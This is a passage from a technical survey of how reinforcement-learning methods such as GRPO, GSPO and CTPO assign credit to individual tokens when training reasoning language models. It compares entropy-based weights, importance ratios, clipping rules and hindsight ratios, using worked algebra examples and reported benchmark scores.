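$C$ is the fork probability, which CreditFilter uses to set the width of its window. Zhao and colleagues call $\kappa$ the fork consequence. At the choice between "factor" and "expand", two draws differ half the time and the gap between the action values is 0.8, so $\kappa$ is 0.32 and the product $C\kappa$ is 0.16, the forking value found earlier. At the digit, two draws differ only 18% of the time, but the gap is 1, so $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the product is 0.09.

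Action values can't differ by more than 1, so $\kappa$ is at most one half. Zhao and colleagues extend this into a chain of inequalities:

$$\nu \le \frac{C}{2} \le 1 - \pi_{\max} \le C \le H$$

Here $\pi_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely token. The two middle steps hold because $\sum_k \pi_k^2$ lies between $\pi_{\max}^2$ and $\pi_{\max}$. The last step holds because entropy is the average of $-\ln \pi$, which by Jensen's inequality is at least $-\ln \sum_k \pi_k^2 = -\ln(1 - C)$, and $-\ln(1 - C)$ is at least $C$. At the prefix where "so" has probability 0.7, "but" 0.2 and "wait" 0.1, the terms after $\nu$ are 0.23, 0.30, 0.46 and 0.80.

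Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, connects the two arguments. It implies that $\nu \le I/2$, so a token that reveals little about the outcome also has a small forking value.

These limits matter only where entropy is low. The chain implies that $\nu$ is at most $H/2$, but $\nu$ can never exceed 0.25, so the bound adds no constraint when entropy is above 0.5 nats. In the measurements by Wang and colleagues, every token in the top 20% by entropy was above that level. The bound can therefore justify leaving out confident positions, but not ranking one very uncertain position above another.

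The softmax, which turns the model's raw scores into probabilities, supplies everything needed for $C$, but $\kappa$ depends on what would happen after each alternative, in text the model hasn't written yet. The choice between "So" and "Thus" has the same probabilities as the one between "factor" and "expand", but $\kappa$ is 0 at the first and 0.32 at the second. Any formula that uses only the probabilities at a position, such as the entropy, the fork probability or the margin between the top two tokens, therefore gives the same value for both choices.

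Weighting tokens by $C$ alone therefore assumes that $\kappa$ is about equal for all tokens. Zhao and colleagues found this to be roughly true except among the few percent of tokens with the highest uncertainty.

The ordinary GRPO update already includes the fork probability $C$. He and colleagues derive that an update changes the sampled token's raw score in proportion to $A\,(1 - \pi(y_t \mid s_t))$. Averaged over the tokens the model might draw, $1 - \pi$ is exactly $C$. Even with equal token weights, GRPO therefore changes the scores very little where the model is certain, and an entropy weight applies a similar factor a second time. A mask that drops the most confident 80% of tokens therefore probably removes much less than 80% of the update.

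### Four hard cases

The table adds two positions to those of the algebra problem. At the habitual mistake, from the earlier example, the model writes a fatal token 98% of the time, though the alternative would succeed 80% of the time. At the rare slip, the model miscopies a minus sign 1% of the time and then always fails. Otherwise, it has an 80% chance of success.

| Position | Entropy $H$ | Information $I$ | Fork probability $C$ | Consequence $\kappa$ | Forking value $\nu$ |
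|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" or "Thus" | 0.693 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| "Factor" or "expand" | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.160 |
| Digit | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| Habitual mistake | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.039 | 0.32 | 0.013 |
| Rare slip | 0.056 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.32 | 0.006 |

Entropy can be high where the choice has no effect, as with "So" and "Thus". Synonyms also inflate the entropy of choices that do matter. Suppose the model has two equally likely words for factoring and two for expanding, each with a probability of 0.25. The entropy doubles to 1.386 nats, but the forking value is still 0.16 and the information is still 0.368. The fork probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while $\kappa$ falls to 0.21 because some of the forks now lead to the same method. Weighting by entropy would double this position's credit only because the model has more ways to word the same decision.

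A model can also become uncertain because it has already made a mistake. *ACPO* (2026) compares correct and incorrect responses to the same AIME problems. It marks the first substantive error in each incorrect response and aligns it with the corresponding passage in the correct one. On average, entropy was similar in both before the error and clearly higher in the incorrect responses afterwards. If an error has cut the chance of success to 2%, the forking values of all later positions add up to only 0.0196 on average, however uncertain the model becomes.

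This complicates a finding by He and colleagues that failed responses contain more highly uncertain tokens than successful ones. They interpret it as support for correcting the model at uncertain positions, but some of those tokens may result from the failure. *ACPO* instead concentrates penalties on confident tokens, as Yeo and colleagues do. However, the comparison shows only that entropy, on average, didn't clearly predict the errors, not that confident tokens caused them.

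When a model nearly always makes the same mistake, entropy and forking value are both low, so low entropy correctly indicates a low contribution as defined here. The consequence $\kappa$ is 0.32, as high as for "factor" and "expand", but the model so rarely writes anything but the mistake that the choice accounts for little of the variation in outcomes. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that entropy-based methods treat confident passages as worth protecting and fail to separate consistently correct patterns from repeated mistakes.

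Telling these apart takes information from outside the model's own probabilities. *TIP* (2026) gets it from a teacher model in on-policy distillation, where a student model writes the text and learns to match the stronger teacher's probabilities for each token. *TIP* trained students only on tokens where the student was certain and the teacher disagreed. For one Qwen3 student, these were fewer than 10% of all tokens, yet the student scored 76.1% on MATH, compared with 76.7% when trained on every token. Training on the same number of tokens selected by disagreement alone did worse, and reached a similar score only with five times as many tokens.

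Confident positions can therefore hold much of what a student has to learn. But the teacher also shows the student which token would have been better, and a reward of 0 or 1 for the whole response does not, so an outcome-based method might not be able to find the same tokens.

Just before the model copies the minus sign, its chance of success is 0.792, so the wrong sign contributes −0.79 and the right one 0.008. But the position's entropy is only 0.056 nats and its forking value only 0.006, because the model rarely writes the wrong sign.

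He et al. note that their bound covers the average log ratio at a position, not the log ratio of every token the model might draw there. Here, failure is 4.8 times as likely after the wrong sign as before it, so the log ratio is 1.57, which is 28 times the entropy. A mask that keeps only the top 20% of tokens by entropy would leave out the wrong sign, even though it ruined the response.

A single token's contribution is also limited, but by the probability of the token itself. The contribution equals $1 - \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$ times the difference in success between the sampled token and the average alternative, so its size can't exceed $1 - \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$. This limit is 0.01 for the right sign and 0.99 for the wrong one. Surprisal depends on the same probability, so it would flag the wrong sign where entropy would not.

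This too is only an upper limit, and it doesn't show whether the contribution is positive or negative. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, the rare tokens include "wait", which can open a new line of reasoning, and words such as "cost" and "fine" that make no sense in the context. Useful words like "wait" had higher probabilities on average than the irrelevant ones, so the method discards tokens below a probability threshold as presumed noise. Upweighting rare tokens also risks destabilizing training, because tokens with both low probability and low entropy are main drivers of instability, according to the review of earlier work in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026).

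The bound limits the contribution of each confident position separately, but it constrains the combined contribution of thousands of them much less. Each position where the model might slip matters little on average. Removing the wrong sign altogether, for example, would raise the chance of success only from 0.792 to 0.8. But if each of 10,000 tokens has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal error and the model is otherwise certain, 63% of responses fail, even though the entropy at each position is only about 0.001 nats. Every one of those failures begins at a position that an entropy threshold would treat as settled.

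### Which choice the model is uncertain about

Researchers who use entropy to shorten chains of thought face the same ambiguity. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (Candussio, Scalena et al., 2026) finds no consensus on whether high-entropy tokens mark forks in the reasoning or only the model's uncertainty. Some of the studies it reviews treat low-entropy tokens as redundant, while another improved accuracy by discarding high-entropy ones.

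Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, trace part of the confusion to the fact that one number covers several choices. Before writing "Wait" or "12", the model in effect decides whether to write a connective at all. It then decides which connective or, failing that, which substantive token. Their main word list has 71 reasoning connectives plus formatting tokens, and every other token counts as content. If $g$ is the total probability of the tokens on the list, the entropy splits exactly into three parts:

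$$H = H_b(g) + g\,H_{\text{conn}} + (1 - g)\,H_{\text{cont}}$$

The term $H_b(g) = -g\ln g - (1-g)\ln(1-g)$ is the uncertainty about whether a connective comes next. $H_{\text{conn}}$ is the entropy among the listed tokens when the model writes one of them, and $H_{\text{cont}}$ is the entropy among all other tokens when it doesn't.

Papamichalis and Ruane construct two positions that total entropy and content entropy rank in opposite orders. One is at the boundary between two thoughts, and the other is in the middle of a calculation.

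| Part of the entropy | Boundary between thoughts | Middle of a calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to write a connective, $H_b(g)$ | 0.693 | 0.098 |
| Which connective, $g\,H_{\text{conn}}$ | 0.805 | 0.033 |
| Which content, $(1-g)\,H_{\text{cont}}$ | 0.042 | 1.316 |
| Total $H$ | 1.540 | 1.447 |
| Content entropy $H_{\text{cont}}$ | 0.083 | 1.343 |

A rule that selects the position with the higher total entropy would pick the boundary, where the connective is uncertain but the content that follows is nearly determined. The boundary's content entropy is one-sixteenth of the calculation's.

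To find out how common this is, Papamichalis and Ruane measured models with up to 3 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. They took the 20% of positions with the highest total entropy and counted those where the two connective parts together exceeded the content part. The share was 26% to 41% in models trained further on mathematics or distilled from a reasoning model, 19% to 24% in the general, coding and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, and at most 3% in the older GPT-2 and Pythia models. On the same texts, it rose from 21% in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 28% in the mathematics version and 41% in a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

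Even in the distilled model, uncertainty about content was the larger part at most of the selected positions. But ranking by content entropy would change the selection considerably, since only 60% of the top positions by total entropy were also in the top 20% by content entropy.

Papamichalis and Ruane also tested which measure is better for choosing the tokens to keep when shortening a chain of thought. They gave the shortened text back to the model and asked for the answer. Given half the tokens of its solutions to grade-school problems, the distilled model answered 20% correctly when the most surprising tokens were kept, and 52% when surprisal was computed among content tokens only. With a randomly chosen contiguous block of the same length, it answered 62% correctly.

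Some of this accuracy came from copying, because the text often stated the answer before the end. Deleting those statements and the final sentence lowered the scores to 8%, 12% and 41%. After this correction, no method of scoring individual tokens beat a random block in any of the five settings. The test measures which text is useful to read again, not which choices changed the outcome. The researchers also found no clear benefit from content entropy in their training experiments.

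Like total entropy, content entropy measures how often the model would write something else, but not the consequences of doing so. It excludes the uncertainty between "So" and "Thus", but not between "this" and "it", which the main list counts as content.

Content entropy may also leave out too much, since connectives can steer what follows. Papamichalis and Ruane illustrate this with a model that first writes "Wait" or "So" with equal probability, then always gives one answer after "Wait" and another after "So". Content entropy is zero at both positions, because the first involves no choice of content and the second has no uncertainty left. Yet the two answers are equally likely. If only one of them is correct, the connective has a forking value of 0.25, which is the entire variance in correctness.

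One experiment substituted different connectives in the chains of thought of the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model to measure how much real connectives affect what the model writes next. The connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the first content token after it (95% interval 0.76 to 0.85), so the model doesn't treat its connectives as interchangeable.

But this measures a connective's influence on the next content token, which may differ only because "because" and "so" call for different grammar. The entropy of a right-or-wrong outcome is at most 0.693 nats, so correctness can't account for all of the 0.81 nats and may account for very little of it. Finding out whether a connective changes the chance of success requires letting the model continue to a final answer.

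## Importance ratios between the updated and the sampling policy

GRPO already multiplies a different number into the update at every token, the importance ratio. Some researchers therefore describe GRPO as a method with token-level credit. Min, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences*, for instance, write that its token ratios preserve fine-grained credit assignment. The purpose of the ratio, however, is to correct for samples that came from an older version of the model. (Ratios to a reference model, or to a model that knows the outcome, serve other purposes.)

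### What the ratio corrects

In the earlier example, updates raised the probability of "but" from 0.20 to 0.25. Among 100 old draws there are about 20 uses of "but", while the updated model would write 25. Counting each old "but" 1.25 times, which is its ratio, makes up the difference. This is importance sampling, and it works for the average of any quantity $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x)}\,f(x)\right]$$

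At the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so multiplying the response advantage by the ratio has no effect. If the trainer takes only one step per batch, this is true of every update.

In practice the first ratios are slightly off. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, point out that trainers usually generate responses with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and that the two give slightly different probabilities for the same model. Writing $\mu_{\text{old}}$ for the probabilities in the sampling software, they split the ratio in two:

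$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

The first factor is a numerical discrepancy and has nothing to do with what a token contributed. The second reflects the updates since sampling.

That second factor, the ratio, reproduces whatever credit the earlier update gave, including its errors. In the algebra problem, one exact gradient step with a step size of 1 raises the probability of "factor" from 0.5 to 0.60, a ratio of 1.2, and leaves the ratio for "So" at 1. These ratios can look like a measure of contribution, but that information came from the rewards in the first update. If the trainer had instead taken the step on a single response with "factor" and a wrong digit, using an advantage of −0.5, the ratios for both "So" and "factor" would have dropped to 0.76.

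A token's importance ratio often doesn't reflect that token's own credit. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split each batch into four mini-batches and take one step on each. When the trainer reaches the fourth mini-batch, it has not yet used any of the responses in it, so their ratios have changed only because updates on other responses changed the shared parameters.

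### Four ways to form the ratio

Correcting for the current token alone is incomplete, because the updated model may also be more or less likely to reach that token's prefix. Suppose updates have raised the probability of "factor" from 0.5 to 0.8. Half the digits in the old responses follow "factor", but the updated model would write 80% of its digits after it. The token ratio at the digit depends only on the digit's own probabilities, so it leaves this share at 50%. Multiplying it by the ratio for "factor", 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, corrects the share to 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8.

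*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies the ratios of all tokens up to and including the current one. The paper calls the resulting algorithm CTPO and compares this cumulative ratio with three others.

| Ratio | Formula | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token (GRPO) | $\rho_t$ | Ignores changes in the probability of the prefix | Low at any length |
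| Full sequence | $\prod_{u=1}^{T}\rho_u$ | None | Grows exponentially with response length |
| Geometric mean (GSPO) | $\big(\prod_{u=1}^{T}\rho_u\big)^{1/T}$ | Removes most of the correction | Shrinks with response length |
| Cumulative (CTPO) | $\prod_{u=1}^{t}\rho_u$ | None if each token has its own advantage | Grows exponentially with position, but stays below the full sequence |

If each token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.001, the full-sequence ratio is $1.001^{1000}$, or about 2.7, so the updated model is 2.7 times as likely to write this response as the old one was. The geometric mean of the token ratios is 1.001. The cumulative ratio rises from 1.001 at the first token to 1.65 at the 500th and 2.7 at the last. An unbiased estimate of the updated model's success rate would weight this response by 2.7, but GSPO weights it by 1.001.

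The exact correction is rarely usable because its variance is too large. Suppose the token ratios vary independently, each with a standard deviation of about 3% (a variance of 0.001). The variance of a product of $t$ ratios is then $1.001^t - 1$, by the formula Zhang and colleagues derive. The product's standard deviation is 1.3 after 1,000 tokens and 148 after 10,000, so a few responses would dominate the batch. The geometric mean of 10,000 token ratios has a standard deviation of only about 0.0003. The cumulative ratio has lower variance than the full product because it leaves out the ratios of later tokens, which average to 1 and add only noise.

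The proof that the cumulative ratio is unbiased assumes an advantage that doesn't depend on anything after the token. But CTPO, like GRPO, trains with the response advantage, which depends on how the old policy finished the response. If the updated model succeeds half the time after "expand" instead of 10% of the time, weighting by the cumulative ratio at "expand" still values the choice using the old 10% success rate. Using the full-sequence ratio would correct this by counting each right digit after "expand" five times.

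None of the four formulas includes the reward. They differ in how well they correct for stale samples and how much noise they add. In the example of 1,000 equal ratios, their values would not depend on which token decided the answer.

### Should the unit of correction match the unit of reward?

GSPO, which researchers at Alibaba developed and used for their Qwen3 models, gives all tokens of a response the geometric mean $s_i$ as their ratio. Leaving clipping aside, its update for one response is

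$$s_i\,A_i\,\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} g_{i,t}$$

Zheng and colleagues argue that importance sampling relies on averaging many draws, whereas GRPO has only one draw from each next-token distribution. They conclude that GRPO's token ratios correct nothing and add noise, which accumulates over long responses. In their view, a trainer should optimise at the same level at which it hands out rewards. The verifier scores whole responses, so each response should have a single ratio.

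The argument about single draws is weaker than it seems, because a model normally writes any particular long response only once too, and in both cases the averaging happens over the batch. GSPO's ratio also isn't the importance weight of the response. The ratio can be 1.001 when the weight is 2.7.

Several of the same researchers later explained why the units need not match. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng and colleagues write each token ratio as $1 + x_t$ with a small $x_t$ and expand the product:

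$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1 + x_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t$$

The right-hand side leads to an objective with a separate ratio for each token. Token-level training is therefore a first-order approximation to maximising the reward of whole responses. It is sound as long as the two policies are close, and they have to be very close when responses are long. If every token has a ratio of 1.001, the sum gives 1.10 and the product 1.105 for 100 tokens, but 2 and 2.7 for 1,000 tokens. This later paper went back to clipping individual tokens in its experiments and reports that it worked decently.

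The stronger case for GSPO is that it makes training more stable. Its main test used a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, which activates only some groups of parameters, called experts, for each token. After one update, about 10% of the experts that the model activated for the same response were different, so token ratios fluctuated for reasons unrelated to the reward. GRPO trained properly only when the researchers forced the model to reuse its original choice of experts. GSPO didn't need this, probably because a mean over thousands of tokens averages out the fluctuations. It also reached higher accuracy with the same amount of computation. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of training agents in several stages, uses GSPO at every stage and gives the same argument about matching units.

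None of this helps locate credit within the response. In the algebra problem, GSPO gives "So", "factor" and the digit the same weight, and it still penalises all three when a response contains "factor" and a wrong digit. *HISPO* (2026) criticises GSPO for treating a chain of thought as one unit, and Min and colleagues make a similar criticism. But GSPO loses little by dropping the token ratios, since they didn't measure each token's contribution.

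### Clipping as a token weight

Even so, the ratio does act as a token weight once the policy has moved. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, write GRPO's update at a token as $\rho_t M_t A\, g_t$. The mask $M_t$ expresses the clipping rule: it is 0 for tokens with a ratio above $1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ in a successful response or below $1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ in a failed one, and 1 for all others. The effective weight is $\rho_t M_t$. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, it is never more than 1.2 in a successful response, but it has no upper bound in a failed one, where a token whose probability has tripled gets three times the penalty. (Some trainers add a separate cap for this reason.)

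Clipping removes the gradient from tokens whose probability has already moved far in the direction of their response's advantage. The model was uncertain about most of these tokens. If a token has one alternative and a probability of 0.5, a gradient step of size 1 on the logits with an advantage of 1 raises its probability to 0.73, a ratio of 1.46. The same step raises a probability of 0.99 to only 0.9902, a ratio of 1.0002. GRPO's clipping therefore tends to exclude the tokens that entropy weights are meant to emphasise.

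Clipping can also remove the tokens that contributed most. Take 40 responses to the algebra problem in the expected proportions, and suppose earlier updates have raised the probability of "factor" to 0.62 and lowered that of "expand" to 0.38, for ratios of 1.24 and 0.76. Of the 20 responses with "factor", 18 succeed, and clipping removes "factor" from the update in all 18. Of the 20 with "expand", 18 fail, and clipping removes "expand" from the update in those. The remaining four responses penalize "factor" in two failures and reward "expand" in two successes, so every update left at this position favors the worse choice. Meanwhile, "So" and "Thus" stay in the update in all 40 responses.

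Clipping is meant to do this, because it keeps the policy close to the one that generated the samples until new samples are drawn. Yao and colleagues tested removing the opposing updates that clipping still allows. Their two-sided mask drops every token outside the limits, whatever the outcome, which in the example would exclude "factor" and "expand" from the update in all 40 responses. Models trained this way improved quickly at first but tended to collapse later. An asymmetric version, which restores the opposing updates only for tokens with ratios below 0.4 or above 3, gave a better balance of speed and stability.

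CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, goes the other way and silences no tokens. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the trainer clips the ratio itself and uses the result as a fixed weight:

$$w_t = \text{clip}(\rho_t,\ 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})$$

With the same limits as before, "factor" would keep a weight of 1.2 and "expand" a weight of 0.8 in all the responses, so the update would still favour "factor". However, the policy would be less restrained. Zheng et al. expect this to make training unstable, because training with their own token-level method collapsed when they removed the mask and took several steps per batch.

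GSPO clips whole responses based on the geometric mean of their tokens' importance ratios, with limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004 in the main experiment. If one token in a successful 1,000-token response doubles in probability and the others stay the same, the mean is 1.0007 and GSPO excludes all 1,000 tokens from the gradient, while GRPO would exclude only the one that changed. The same limits allow longer responses to change more in total probability. A 1,000-token response can become about 1.5 times as likely before GSPO clips it, and a 10,000-token response about 55 times as likely.

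GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, excluding them from the gradient, and still learned faster. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. The result also shows that a method can discard many tokens without regard to their contribution and still train well. Good results from a method that selects tokens by a proxy therefore do not by themselves show that the proxy tracks contribution.

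### Training with and without the ratio

Yao and colleagues separated the ratio's two roles by removing the multiplier $\rho_t$ and keeping the mask. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. In one setting, the samples were 8 to 23 updates old. The versions with and without the multiplier performed almost identically, and both matched GRPO. Plain REINFORCE, which has neither the multiplier nor the mask, collapsed. Widening the limits from 0.8 and 1.2 to 0.4 and 3 sped up learning without making it unstable, except when the model learned from a fixed set of responses written before training. Results were similar for a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to call software tools.

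Yao and colleagues then repeated the comparison with GSPO's ratio and response-level clipping on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, refreshing the sampling policy every eight updates. The learning curves with and without the multiplier again mostly overlapped. They call these results preliminary and conclude that GSPO probably works because of its clipping.

The GSPO comparison could hardly have had a different result, because the limits were 0.9994 and 1.0008. The multiplier could therefore strengthen the update from a successful response by at most 0.08%, and the geometric means of long responses stay close to 1 even without limits. The GRPO comparison is more informative because the multiplier could change a token's weight by 20% or more before clipping took effect. If those differences had been valuable token-level credit, removing them should have slowed learning. Both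 versions still used the ratio to decide what to clip, so the experiments don't show that the ratio can be dropped entirely.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, which appeared about two months later, reports a result that is compatible with Yao and colleagues' finding, though it looks like the opposite. The paper doesn't discuss their test. Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with one step per batch. When they left out the ratio, entropy dropped sharply and training soon collapsed. With one step per batch, the ratio corrects only for the discrepancy between the sampling and training software, which they had made large on purpose by sampling with 8-bit numbers and training with 16-bit ones. Yao and colleagues instead removed a correction for updates made since sampling. In neither case does the ratio help by identifying important tokens.

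Zheng et al. also found that, once training was stable, runs with one step per batch and runs with several reached similar peak accuracy. With one step per batch, the part of the ratio that comes from policy updates is always 1, so its variation between tokens in the other runs doesn't seem to have improved peak accuracy.

### Hybrid ratios

Several newer methods try to combine GSPO's stability with differences between tokens. DHPO, by Min and colleagues, mixes the two ratios:

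$$m_t = w_t\,\rho_t + (1 - w_t)\,s$$

In one version $w_t$ is 0.5 everywhere. In the other it is the token's entropy, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so $m_t$ depends more on a token's own ratio when the token is uncertain. DHPO clips each ratio within its own limits before mixing them. Unlike the weights in earlier sections, entropy here doesn't set how much credit a token gets. At the first update both ratios are 1, so $m_t$ is 1 whatever the entropy.

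*ESPO* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the tokens of a response into groups with similar entropy and gives each group the geometric mean of its tokens' ratios. Groups with higher entropy also get wider clipping limits, which counteracts the tendency of ordinary clipping to remove uncertain tokens from the update. Sheng and colleagues describe the advantage as token-level, but their formula contains only the response's reward, so the advantage is the same for all tokens in the response.

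ESPO does weight tokens by entropy elsewhere, because it averages the update within each group first and then over the groups. If a response has 900 confident tokens in one group and 100 uncertain ones in another, each uncertain token counts nine times as much as a confident one, even at the first update. HISPO also uses entropy to divide the response, but into segments.

Two other methods correct for the prefix. The first, CTPO, uses the cumulative ratio, whose logarithm has a spread that grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$ at token position $t$. With fixed limits, clipping removed almost no early tokens from the update but up to 20% of late ones. CTPO therefore widens the limits with position, to $e^{-0.025\sqrt t}$ and $e^{0.05\sqrt t}$. They go from 0.98 and 1.05 at the first token to 0.11 and 88 at the 8,000th.

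Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, start from the same product but take its $t$-th root:

$$\tilde\rho_t = \Big(\prod_{u=1}^{t}\rho_u\Big)^{1/t}$$

This method, TAPO, narrows the limits along the response, from 0.2 on either side of 1 to 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above. When Cai and colleagues used the product without the root, training was highly unstable. Taking the root solves that problem but removes most of the correction. With 1,000 equal ratios, as in the example, the full correction for the last token is a factor of 2.7, but TAPO applies 1.001, as GSPO does. The practical difference from GSPO is that a shift late in the response no longer stops earlier tokens from contributing to the update.

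The table gives average scores on mathematics benchmarks. The two ESPO rows use the same problems but different models, and the other rows each use a different set of problems, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Hybrid and model size | GRPO or DAPO | GSPO | CISPO | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHPO, 1.7B | 39.7 (GRPO) | 39.3 | 43.8 | 44.3 |
| ESPO, 14B | 41.1 (DAPO) | 41.4 | 44.7 | 44.8 |
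| ESPO, 30B mixture of experts | 33.2 (DAPO) | 33.4 | 41.1 | 42.5 |
| CTPO, 14B, with code execution | 54.6 (GRPO) | 55.5 | not tested | 58.8 |
| TAPO, 8B | 27.7 (GRPO) | 35.1 | 30.5 | 41.0 |

The hybrids score highest in every row, but their developers ran these comparisons. GSPO is within a point of the token-level method in four of the five rows. The gap is larger in the last row, but DAPO, which also uses token ratios, scored 34.6 there, almost the same as GSPO. Matching the unit of reward therefore did not consistently improve accuracy. CISPO came within 0.5 points of the hybrid in the first two rows simply by keeping all tokens in the update.

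The comparisons also suggest that clipping matters more than the choice of ratio. With fixed clipping limits, CTPO's average on the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 58.8 to 55.7, close to GSPO's 55.5. Most of that drop came from AIME 2025, where the score fell by 9.5 points, compared with at most 1.6 on any of the other three contests. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, RIPO, which keeps the plain token ratio and changes how clipping works, came second with an average of 40.5, half a point below TAPO.

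## Probability ratios that carry information about the outcome

The importance ratio compares two versions of the policy, and neither version's probabilities depend on whether the answer is right. Replacing the numerator with the token's probability among successful responses would make the ratio measure credit exactly. A language model doesn't supply that probability, so some researchers approximate it, and others use the ratio between the trained model and the model it started from.

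### The ratio that gives exact credit

As in the earlier argument about entropy, let $h$ be a token's probability once the outcome is known. Bayes' rule gives its ratio to the ordinary probability, for success on the left and for failure on the right:

$$\frac{h(x \mid s, 1)}{\pi(x \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,x)}{V}, \qquad \frac{h(x \mid s, 0)}{\pi(x \mid s)} = \frac{1 - Q(s,x)}{1 - V}$$

| Token in the algebra problem | Ratio given success | Ratio given failure | Contribution δ |
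|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "factor" | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| "expand" | 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| Right digit after "factor" | 1.11 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong digit after "factor" | 0 | 10 | −0.9 |

In a failed response, a ratio below 1 means that the token made failure less likely, as with the 0.2 for "factor". Given $V$, either ratio is enough to calculate the contribution $\delta$, which equals $V$ times (the first ratio minus 1) and also $1 - V$ times (1 minus the second ratio). For "factor", both give 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A trainer with these ratios could therefore reward "factor" even in a response that fails because of a wrong digit, which no non-negative weight on the response advantage can do.

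The idea comes from *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019), which judges past actions by their relevance to the eventual outcome. One of its formulas multiplies the return by $1 - \pi/h$, where $h$ is the action's probability given that return. With rewards of 0 and 1, only successful responses produce nonzero credit. "Factor" gets 1 − 1/1.8 = 0.44 in the 90% of cases where it leads to success, so it averages 0.4. "Expand" gets 1 − 1/0.2 = −4 in the 10% of cases where it leads to success, so it averages −0.4. The averages are exact, but a lucky success after a poor choice results in a large penalty.

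Harutyunyan et al. trained a separate model to predict the action from the state and the return, and tested it on small illustrative tasks. Almost every prefix in a long chain of thought occurs only once, so estimating $h$ by counting would require sampling many continuations from the same prefix and checking how often the successful ones begin with the token. The entropy bound in He et al. starts from this ratio, but they use the ratio only for analysis because training with it would require these continuations or an additional model.

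The problem is easier for agents that can reach the same state by different routes. *GraphHCA* (2026) assumes that each action leads to one known next state and that the chance of success depends only on that state. The ratio given success is then the next state's success rate divided by the current state's, and every visit to a state can help estimate its success rate. In text, the state is the whole prefix, so different token sequences never reach the same state.

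### OPPO: the correct answer in the prompt

OPPO, Li and colleagues' method, adds the correct answer to the prompt to estimate each token's probability conditional on success. The model scores each token of a finished response with and without the answer, which takes one extra pass over the text but doesn't require generating new continuations.

In exact form, the method keeps a running value and updates its odds at every token:

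$$\frac{V_{t+1}}{1 - V_{t+1}} = \lambda_t\,\frac{V_t}{1 - V_t}, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{h(y_t \mid s_t, 1)}{h(y_t \mid s_t, 0)}$$

For "factor", $\lambda$ is 1.8/0.2 = 9. Even odds become nine to one, so the value rises from 0.5 to 0.9, as it should.

OPPO approximates $h(y_t \mid s_t, 1)$ by the token's probability with the answer in the prompt, although a model that has seen the answer may write differently from one that succeeds without seeing it. It approximates $h(y_t \mid s_t, 0)$ by the token's ordinary probability. Li and colleagues note that this second approximation is least accurate when the value is near one half, where a token can also matter most. Even if the first approximation were perfect, the second would reduce $\lambda$ for "factor" from 9 to 1.8. The value would then rise only to 0.64, for a contribution of 0.14, while "expand" would get −0.33.

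The starting value comes from the group's success rate, adjusted slightly so that it is never 0 or 1. The trainer limits each $\log\lambda_t$ to between −3 and 3 and uses the change in value at each token as that token's raw credit. It then replaces the sign of that credit with the sign of the response advantage and normalises across the group.

With the sign replaced, "factor" gets −0.14 in a failed response before normalisation. "Expand" gets 0.33 in a successful one, more than "factor" would get there. OPPO still depends on replacing the sign. Without this step, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 49.5% for the full method and 46.4% for GRPO, and its training reward began to fall after about 150 steps. Exact ratios would already have the right sign, so this suggests that the approximate ones often don't. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to tokens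 that merely correlate with the known answer.

The credit also depends on the running value. For a small change, it is approximately $V_t(1 - V_t)\log\lambda_t$, which shrinks toward zero once the outcome is nearly settled. Without the running-value factor, the AIME score dropped to 46.8%. When a 32-billion-parameter model scored the tokens instead, the AIME score rose to 51.3%, though some of that gain may come from learning from a stronger teacher. Li and colleagues report that the running values are well calibrated at intermediate points in the response. However, the credits along a response should sum to $R - V_1$, and the error in their sum grows with response length.

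### CSCR: opposite verdicts, similar shifts

Exact ratios have a property that makes approximations easy to check. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, a token's two ratios average to 1:

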